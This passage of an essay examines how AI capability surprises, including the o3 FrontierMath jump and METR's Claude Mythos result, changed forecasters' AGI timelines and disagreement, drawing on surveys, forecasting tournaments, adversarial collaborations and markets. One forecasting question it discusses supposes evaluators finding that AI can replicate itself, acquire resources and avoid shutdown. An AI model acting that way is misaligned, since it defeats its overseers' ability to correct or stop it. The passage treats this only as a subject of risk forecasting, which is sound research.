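LEAP's next two waves can't show how the proof affected timeline forecasts, because both came before it and neither summary reports a repeated timeline question. Wave 9, from May and June 2026, covered risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Wave 10, from June and July, covered benefits. The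 institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

These conditional forecasts help separate disagreement about what rapid progress would do from disagreement about how likely it is. If a surprise changes only an expert's view of how likely rapid progress is, her conditional forecasts should stay roughly the same while her unconditional ones move.

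The panel already has much of the data needed to study reactions to the proof. In 2025, many members gave a probability for a Millennium Prize solution, with written reasons, and in the spring of 2026 they gave an AGI date. If the organisers ask for AGI dates again, they can compare how the ranges and central estimates changed for members who were more and less surprised by the proof. They can also use the written reasons to separate members who doubted AI's mathematical ability from those who only expected the Clay Institute to be slow. But many other AI results have appeared since the spring, and the members most surprised by the proof may have reacted differently to those too.

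## A survey interrupted by the o3 announcement

On 30 November 2024, AI Digest opened a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the new score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had responded before the announcement.

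The survey stayed open until 20 January 2025, so the o3 announcement divided respondents into people who had seen the result and people who hadn't. Economists would call this a natural experiment. Such a division can work almost as well as random assignment if the two groups are otherwise alike, but these groups may well have differed in other ways.

### Early and late forecasts

The organisers scored 413 forecasters. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 of them answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it.

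On FrontierMath, Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the late median about 10 points above it, which makes them roughly 10% and 50%. The median for the whole survey, 40%, was almost exactly right, but it combined early forecasts that were much too low with late ones that were somewhat too high. If OpenAI had announced o3 a few weeks later, the overall median would probably have been well below 40%.

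| Benchmark | People who answered | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast, whole survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 353 | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 380 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer-use tasks) | 352 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
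| Cybench | 345 | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |

For the other four benchmarks, Binksmith and colleagues chart early and late answers, but in the text they say only that later forecasts were generally more bullish. The median forecast for FrontierMath changed a lot, but they give no figures for the spread of either group on any benchmark, so the published numbers don't show whether disagreement rose or fell.

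Suppose the middle half of the early answers ran from 5% to 30%. With a late median of 50%, o3 would have reduced disagreement if the middle half of the late answers ran from 45% to 55%, but increased it if they ran from 30% to 80%. If the 353 answers were divided in the same proportion as the whole survey, an analyst could detect a change of about a sixth in the standard deviation, so the organisers' data could probably show whether disagreement rose or fell.

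The 80% ranges that some respondents added are weak evidence about individual uncertainty. Of the 132 valid ranges for FrontierMath, 31 missed the actual score. If a third of the ranges came from early respondents, and a fifth of the late ranges missed, as expected from well-calibrated respondents, then only about 30% of the early ranges missed. In that case, many early respondents thought a score of 40% was quite possible, even though their median forecast was near 10%. If no late ranges missed, then about 70% of the early ones did, which would mean early respondents were badly overconfident. Separate figures for the two groups would show which case is closer to the truth, and whether ranges became wider or narrower after o3.

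The organisers could also split the answers about HLMI, but they have published no such comparison. Respondents gave only the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, so a split would show disagreement but not individual uncertainty. The question covered "every cognitive task", whereas AI Impacts asks about every task, so the survey's median of 2030 is not directly comparable with the 2047 from AI Impacts.

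### What else could have changed the spread

The organisers recruited people through X, their mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known researchers, including Greenblatt and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, shared their own forecasts, which probably brought in some of their followers. If one researcher's like-minded followers joined late, the late answers would be closer together even if nobody had changed their mind. The answers would be further apart if two researchers with opposing views each brought an audience. Some followers may also have copied the forecasts they saw. People impressed by o3 may have been more likely to join after the announcement, which would make the late group more bullish on everything.

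The benchmarks that o3 left unchanged offer a partial check. OpenAI's announcement raised the best scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, but nobody had publicly tested o3 on Cybench even by May 2025. If late respondents were also more bullish on Cybench, they either took o3 as a sign of faster progress everywhere or were more bullish to begin with. The survey's question about what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem could help separate these explanations. The o3 announcement gave little reason to revise that forecast, so a large difference between early and late respondents would suggest that the two groups differed to begin with.

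It is also not always clear which group a person belongs in. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* saved answers as people entered them and had no final submission, so someone could have forecast SWE-bench Verified in early December and FrontierMath in January.

The questionnaire also changed, because it listed the best score so far for each benchmark and the organisers updated these figures some weeks after the survey opened. Suppose everyone expects FrontierMath scores to rise by 30 points from the figure on the page. People who see 2% will answer 32%, and people who see 24% will answer 54%. An analyst who combined the two groups would find a gap of 22 points, even though everyone agrees about the pace of progress. If the analyst then looked only at answers given after the update, the gap would vanish and respondents would seem to have converged. Epoch AI found signs of this problem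 in respondents' written reasons, where some people with low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had started from 55% instead of o3's 71.7%.

The updated figures were uncertain because the survey's rules excluded results that cost more to produce than paying a human to do the same work, and OpenAI hadn't said how much it spent to reach 25% on FrontierMath. The organisers first estimated o3's score under these rules at 16%, in the comments on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a Manifold betting market that used the survey's question. They raised the estimate to 24% after reconsidering the costs.

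The spread of forecasts could have changed for purely arithmetical reasons, even if the same people had answered the same questionnaire. The best score to date can't fall, so forecasts below 24% no longer made sense once o3 had reached that score, and at least half of the early forecasts were below it. If five people had answered 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and only the lowest three then moved up to 24%, the range would shrink from 65 points to 46. Those three would have accepted a published score, and they might expect no further progress.

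Disagreement can appear to grow on a percentage scale because forecasts have more room to spread out near 50% than near zero. A forecast of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 on solving a typical problem, and multiplying those odds by nine gives 50%, which roughly matches the shift in the medians. If everyone's odds rose by that factor, a person at 5% would move to 32% and a person at 20% to 69%. The gap between them would grow from 15 points to 37, but the ratio of their odds would stay the same. Analysts should therefore compare the spreads in both points and log-odds.

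The highest range in Manifold's market was 30% to 100%, and after the o3 announcement it held 89% of the probability. Traders who expected 35% and traders who expected 95% were betting on the same outcome, so the price looked like near-consensus. Manifold opened a second market with more suitable ranges.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The late group's overshoot on FrontierMath could mean that people overreacted to o3, and Epoch AI thinks they did so slightly. The overshoot was larger on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). When 15 people had answered, their combined median was 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%, so the result fell below the bottom quartile.

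Part of the overshoot, though, came from a difference in testing. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the organisers used Epoch AI's tests for the final result, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in those. Late respondents therefore started about five points too high, which could account for half of their error.

The same thing may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, where the survey's median was seven points too high. Binksmith and colleagues later excluded o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts at each problem. Under their rules, the best score in December 2024 was only 62%, up from 55%.

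On Cybench the forecasts were 20 points too low. The questionnaire gave the best score as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which the organisers didn't know at the time. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72%, still 10 points below the result. Some respondents had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Their low forecasts partly reflected that expectation and don't show that they doubted AI's abilities.

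The largest miss was on revenue, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Here too the starting figure was out of date. The questionnaire put the companies' combined annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's 3.4-fold growth to the corrected figure gives about $22 billion, so the old number explains less than half of the error.

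Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She answered on 13 December, about a week before o3, and forecast revenue of about $17 billion. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. So at least one early respondent was already very bullish about benchmarks, and o3 surprised her mainly in mathematics.

Respondents did less well on the wider effects of AI. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved, because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025.

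### Accurate benchmark forecasts and the date of HLMI

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it by 2030. Epoch AI gives average scores of 0.059 for the later group and −0.014 for the earlier group, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. This weakens what Lifland describes as a naive reading of the survey, that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030 because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030.

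People with earlier dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so a very high or very low result could have favoured one side. But both sides predicted the actual results about equally well, so the likelihood ratio was close to one, and under Bayes' rule they had almost no reason to move closer together.

Benchmark scores may also be the wrong evidence for this dispute. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's timeline can expect the same benchmark progress as Lifland and still think the scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing workers. Revenue is more direct evidence for that disagreement, but the comparison between the two groups covers only the five benchmarks.

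The comparison is a weak test of long timelines. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so roughly four-fifths of the "later" group expected it within about 15 years. Lifland, whose median was around 2031 when he and Erdil were debating this, would have belonged to that group. The two groups may also have differed in the share of members who answered after the o3 announcement, when FrontierMath was easier to forecast.

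### The Mythos result during the 2026 panel wave

The expert panel's three-week wave in spring 2026 was also interrupted. Three days before it closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos, an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR calculates the figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by fitting a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, so Mythos passed it almost eight months early.

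Two of the three remaining days fell on a weekend. If answers arrived at a steady rate, about one in seven came after METR's update, or about 38 of the 264 experts and superforecasters whose answers the institute matched with the first wave. An analyst comparing these 38 with the other 226 could detect a change in spread only if it was larger than about a quarter. If only half of the 38 had seen the update, its effect on that half would need to be about twice as large to be detected.

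Anthropic had already published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, around 7 April, two weeks before the wave opened. In a LessWrong discussion of the card, one commenter used the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to estimate an 80% time horizon of 11 hours, but warned that the method was very unreliable at such high scores. METR's figure would have disappointed a panelist who had believed that estimate and impressed one who had expected 3.4 hours by December.

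Late answers to the time-horizon question would have clustered anyway, because a forecast below 3.1 hours for the end of the year no longer made sense. The same wave's AGI question had no such minimum, so comparing its early and late answers would be more informative, if enough people had answered late.

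## Tournaments and structured debates between forecasters who disagree

In most surveys about AI, people give forecasts but don't debate them. The Forecasting Research Institute has also paid forecasters with opposing views to persuade one another, and has asked them which future events would change their minds. Their answers help explain how a large capability surprise could shorten everyone's timelines and still leave large differences between those timelines.

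### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and other possible threats to humanity. Some of the experts specialised in AI, others in nuclear or biological risks, and others in threats to human survival generally.

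Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that the organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments, to encourage reasoning that made other people more accurate.

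Participants therefore had good reasons to listen to each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.4%.

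The two groups also disagreed about when the first "advanced AI" would exist. The organisers defined this as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
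|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| 5% chance by | 2035 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 50% chance by | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 95% chance by | 2120 | 2097 | 2100 |
| Width of the 90% range, divided by the wait for the 50% date | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Experts expected advanced AI 14 years sooner than superforecasters did. The experts' ranges spanned fewer years but were wider relative to the time remaining until their expected date, so by that measure they were less certain. The two groups didn't converge, even though each group's median date fell well inside the other's 90% range, meaning neither thought the other's date far-fetched.

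Debate did change disagreement within the groups. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the tournament, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%. The fall is better evidence than the rise because there were more than 30 superforecasters but only nine specialists, so one specialist's change of mind could have produced the whole rise. Standard deviations are also sensitive to extreme answers, so the fall could mean that most superforecasters moved closer together or that a few abandoned very late dates.

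Superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on how they interpreted the question. After the tournament, 78 of them gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labor or transform the world as much as if it did. They gave only a 3.8% chance that by then AI would be powerful enough to make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Some answers were hard to reconcile even when the questions were worded almost identically. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years.

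### From 2060 to 2047

In the expert panel of spring 2026, the median AGI date was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. A reader who compared these dates with the tournament's could conclude that, after a run of surprises, the superforecasters' median had moved from 2060 to 2047 and the experts' from 2046 to 2050.

The two sets of dates can't support that conclusion. The 2022 figure for experts comes from about two dozen people, many of whom worked on other risks, whereas the 2026 panel included a much larger group of computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy staff. The definitions also differ. A system could meet the tournament's criteria by conversing well, programming and playing a video game, even if it couldn't do most office jobs at a competitive cost, which the panel's definition requires. Experts in 2026 may have given a later date simply because they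 were forecasting a harder achievement.

The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which removes the part of each person's distribution after that year. This matters less than the other differences. In a rough log-normal fit to the 2022 answers, adding the same condition moves the superforecasters' date about three years earlier and the experts' about one year earlier, so the gap shrinks only from 14 years to 12.

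Superforecasters probably shortened their timelines by more than experts did. They were given the harder definition in 2026 and still gave an earlier date. Their forecasts of AI's impact also rose by more than experts' between 2025 and 2026. But this evidence only concerns the gap between the two groups' medians.

### Who foresaw the Olympiad result

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. But both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

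| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Surprise on a yes-or-no question can be measured as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. This is 6.5 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 3.3 for the experts' 8.6%. The result therefore surprised superforecasters about twice as much as experts and gave them more reason to revise their forecasts.

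An onlooker could use the same figures to judge between the two groups. Specialists had thought the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the other group had, so someone who had trusted both groups' pictures of AI progress equally should now put about 79% on the specialists' picture. The four results aren't independent tests, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so multiplying their ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 would greatly overstate the evidence for the specialists' picture.

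Even knowing who understood AI progress better would not settle the long-run dispute. The institute found no meaningful relationship between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-run risk. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, which could explain this. The comparison covers risk and draws on questions about many subjects besides AI, so it doesn't show whether people with accurate AI forecasts also expected AGI sooner.

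### Eight weeks of debate about AI risk

The deadlock may have arisen because participants had spread their time over too many subjects and never really understood each other. To test this explanation, the institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. Eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, thought such a catastrophe quite likely.

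The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs for moderated video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well. But the median sceptic's forecast had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%.

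Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The same release could instead have raised their forecasts by suggesting that dangerous AI was nearer. A capability surprise can change a forecast through society's reaction to it as well as through what it shows about the technology.

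Sceptics and concerned participants gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 90% and 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems.

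That agreement about 2100 leaves room for large disagreements about timing, since one person could expect such AI in 2035 and another in 2085, and both could give it a 90% chance by 2100. The project was mainly about risk and didn't measure how far apart the participants' AGI dates were. The four-century gap concerns power over the future, which people could date very differently even if they agreed on when AI would match human thinking.

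### How much an event could be expected to narrow the gap

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 near-term events that might change both sides' forecasts, and turned the best into forecasting questions, most about events by 2030. Each participant estimated the probability of each event and the probability of existential catastrophe if that event happened. The organisers then calculated her implied forecast if the event didn't happen, since her current forecast has to be the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely she thought the event was to happen or not.

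Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of discrimination, the amount by which its answer would be expected to reduce disagreement between two people. They measured disagreement by how much each person would gain in accuracy, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. If the two forecasts are $p$ and $q$, adding the two gains gives

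$$J(p,q) = (p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

$$V = J(p,q) - \big[\,c\,J(p_1,q_1) + (1-c)\,J(p_0,q_0)\,\big]$$

Here $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the forecasts if the event happens, $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the forecasts if it doesn't, and $c$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event (the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability). A positive $V$ means they should expect to disagree less after learning whether the event happens, and $V/J(p,q)$ is the share of the disagreement that learning this would remove.

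The best question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers illustrated it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. This pair's result was the median of all 121 such pairings.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the evaluators' finding | 15% | 31.5% | | |
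| Catastrophe forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| Forecast if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Their compromise probability is about 22%, so the expected disagreement is 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or about 1.07. That is 5% less than the present 1.13, which corresponds to roughly one point of the 22.7-point gap. Disagreement shrinks only if evaluators find nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried. If evaluators did find these dangerous abilities, the two would disagree more than they do now.

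The expected narrowing also depends on the two people disagreeing about how likely the event is. If they give it the same probability, today's gap is the weighted average of the two later gaps, so it can shrink after one outcome only if it grows after the other. An event that both think equally unlikely could still bring them together if it happened, but they have no reason to expect the gap to shrink on average. Yael and Blake give the event different probabilities, and the expected gap is still 22.7 points by Yael's 31.5% and 20.9 points by Blake's 15%.

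The results for other questions suggest that impressive AI abilities alone wouldn't have reduced this disagreement:

| Event by 2030 | Median sceptic's probability | Median concerned participant's probability | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 5.4% smaller |
| AI writes new AI software by itself | 2% | 10% | 1.6% smaller |
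| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 2% | 15% | 1.4% smaller |
| AI reaches a set standard in coding | 70% | 65% | 1.0% larger |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 1.6% larger |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their own risk forecasts | 3% | 20% | 10.3% larger |

The row on mathematics is the most relevant to the surprises of 2025 and 2026. Sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve such problems than concerned participants did, and said this would hardly change their risk forecasts. Among those who gave an answer, the median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if AI solved them and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant's forecast was slightly lower if AI solved them, at 20% instead of about 24%. By both groups' forecasts, such a result would leave their disagreement largely unchanged.

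Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether an event should raise or lower their forecasts. Ten of the 22 said that a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

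All these figures come from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. The organisers asked about one event at a time, so several surprises together might shift forecasts more than the separate figures suggest. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they could expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% without contradicting herself, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Forecasts of AGI dates don't usually have this limit, since most forecasters give AGI a substantial chance, and near-term results could well be more informative about dates than about extinction.

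### Asking what people would believe after a test result

In a smaller 2025 study on a question closer to timelines, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", the extra computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

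The participants also said what they would believe if AI achieved specified results in AI research. These are the medians:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

The month-long projects removed nearly four-fifths of the gap, almost entirely because superforecasters changed their forecasts. Day-long tasks narrowed it much less. Participants learned little from imagining that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems from the 2025 survey, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. AI could therefore improve enormously on such a benchmark without surprising them or reducing their disagreement.

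But the table shows only what happens if AI succeeds, which would reconcile the groups. Failure would widen their disagreement. Suppose both groups give AI a 30% chance of succeeding on month-long projects, and treat each group's median as one person's forecast. If AI fails, the superforecasters' probability must fall to about 4%, while the experts' stays near 20%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 16.

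Experts and superforecasters agreed about the speed of AI progress but not about its consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster, but a gap remained. Experts generally took such acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

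The pilot had 18 participants, so one or two people could shift a median noticeably, and individual answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. It is therefore better evidence about which kinds of results might matter than about how large their effects would be.

### Economists who disagree about what AI would do

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, separates disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public assigned probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast economic outcomes, both overall and for each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

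For some outcomes, people also gave a range, once overall and once for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues used these ranges to split the variance of the pooled forecast into four parts, applying the law of total variance first to scenarios and then to forecasters. The table shows each part's share for the economists.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
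|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, almost all of it about what AI would do to the economy. By this accounting, about 98% of that disagreement would remain if they all agreed on the probability of rapid AI progress. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that disputes about AI's economic effects were mainly disputes about how fast AI would improve.

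Economists disagreed about the pace of AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement about pace added little to their disagreement about growth because, as the variance figures imply, they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. If they had expected a difference of five points, with everything else the same, disagreement about pace would have made up about a third of the total disagreement.

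The method also understates disagreement about pace, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The middle half of economists' probabilities for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%, but the method counts someone who expected slow progress and someone who expected moderate progress as agreeing. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could both assume the rapid scenario and still imagine different levels of ability, and that the calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. They think this effect is small, because most people who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

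A surprise that made rapid AI progress certain could increase disagreement about economic growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 7%. Both expect 2% otherwise, so both forecast 2.5% overall and appear to agree. If an AI result then convinces them that progress will be rapid, their forecasts become 3% and 7%.

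The survey contains a milder version of this pattern. The middle half of economists' central forecasts for growth in 2030 ran from 2.0% to 3.0% overall, but from 2.9% to 4.5% in the rapid scenario. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast, which includes each economist's own uncertainty, was also a third larger in the rapid scenario. Economists were less certain about growth under very capable AI, and their overall forecasts were similar partly because they gave that scenario a low probability.

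Beliefs about the pace of AI progress can also change without much effect on economic forecasts. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2030. The two groups contained different economists, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

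Whether disagreement about AI's economic effects extends to timelines depends on the definition of AGI. Forecasters can dispute these effects and still agree on when AGI will arrive if they define it as passing fixed tests. But if AGI means replacing human workers or transforming the economy, a dispute about effects is also partly a dispute about dates, and another record test score may do little to resolve it.

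## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and bond prices

Surveys and tournaments collect forecasts only a few times. Forecasting platforms and markets run every day, so they can show a reaction soon after an AI result. On Metaculus, people submit forecasts without betting. On Manifold they bet a play currency called mana, and on Kalshi and Polymarket they bet real money. Bond investors also bet, indirectly, on how much AI will change the economy. But most of these sources provide a single combined forecast or price, which makes it hard to tell whether a surprise has changed people's uncertainty, their disagreement or both.

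### What a community forecast or a price contains

For a question about a date, each Metaculus forecaster submits a probability distribution, and the site combines these into a community distribution. As with any pooled distribution, its interquartile range reflects both forecasters' individual uncertainty and the disagreement among them, and measuring how much each contributes requires the individual forecasts.

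Yes-or-no questions are more informative about disagreement. Each forecaster gives a single probability, so the range that Metaculus shows beside the central figure reflects differences between people. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed 63 people's forecasts of whether the Riemann hypothesis would prove true if it were settled by 2100. The community forecast was 92%, with a range from 88.7% to 97%. The odds at the top of that range were about four times the odds at the bottom, even though the probabilities look close.

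A market price has no such range beside it. If trader $i$ of $N$ gives an event probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average, the law of total variance becomes

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side depends only on the average. If ten traders all say 50%, their average individual variance is 0.25 and disagreement adds nothing. If five say 10% and five say 90%, their average individual variance is 0.09 and disagreement adds 0.16. In both cases the average is 50% and the total is 0.25. A real price may not equal the average belief, because traders who stake more money have more influence on it.

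A market price can move toward 50%, which looks like high uncertainty because $p(1-p)$ is largest there, even as people become more certain about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. She gives AGI before 2030 a chance of about 2%, and the variance of that yes-or-no forecast is 0.02. A surprise then moves her expected date to the start of 2030 and narrows her standard deviation to two years. Her estimate rises to 50%, and the variance rises to 0.25, more than ten times as large.

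Trading volume reflects changes in disagreement more than its level. A buyer and a seller often trade because they expect different things, but two people who have already placed opposite bets can disagree for years without trading again. Volume also rises when new users arrive. A platform's total volume is weak evidence about AI because much of it comes from sports, which *Mantic Monday* puts at 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. Heavy trading in one AI contract while its price hardly moves would be better evidence that people had read the same news differently, as with the stock analysts discussed earlier.

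### The Metaculus AGI questions since 2020

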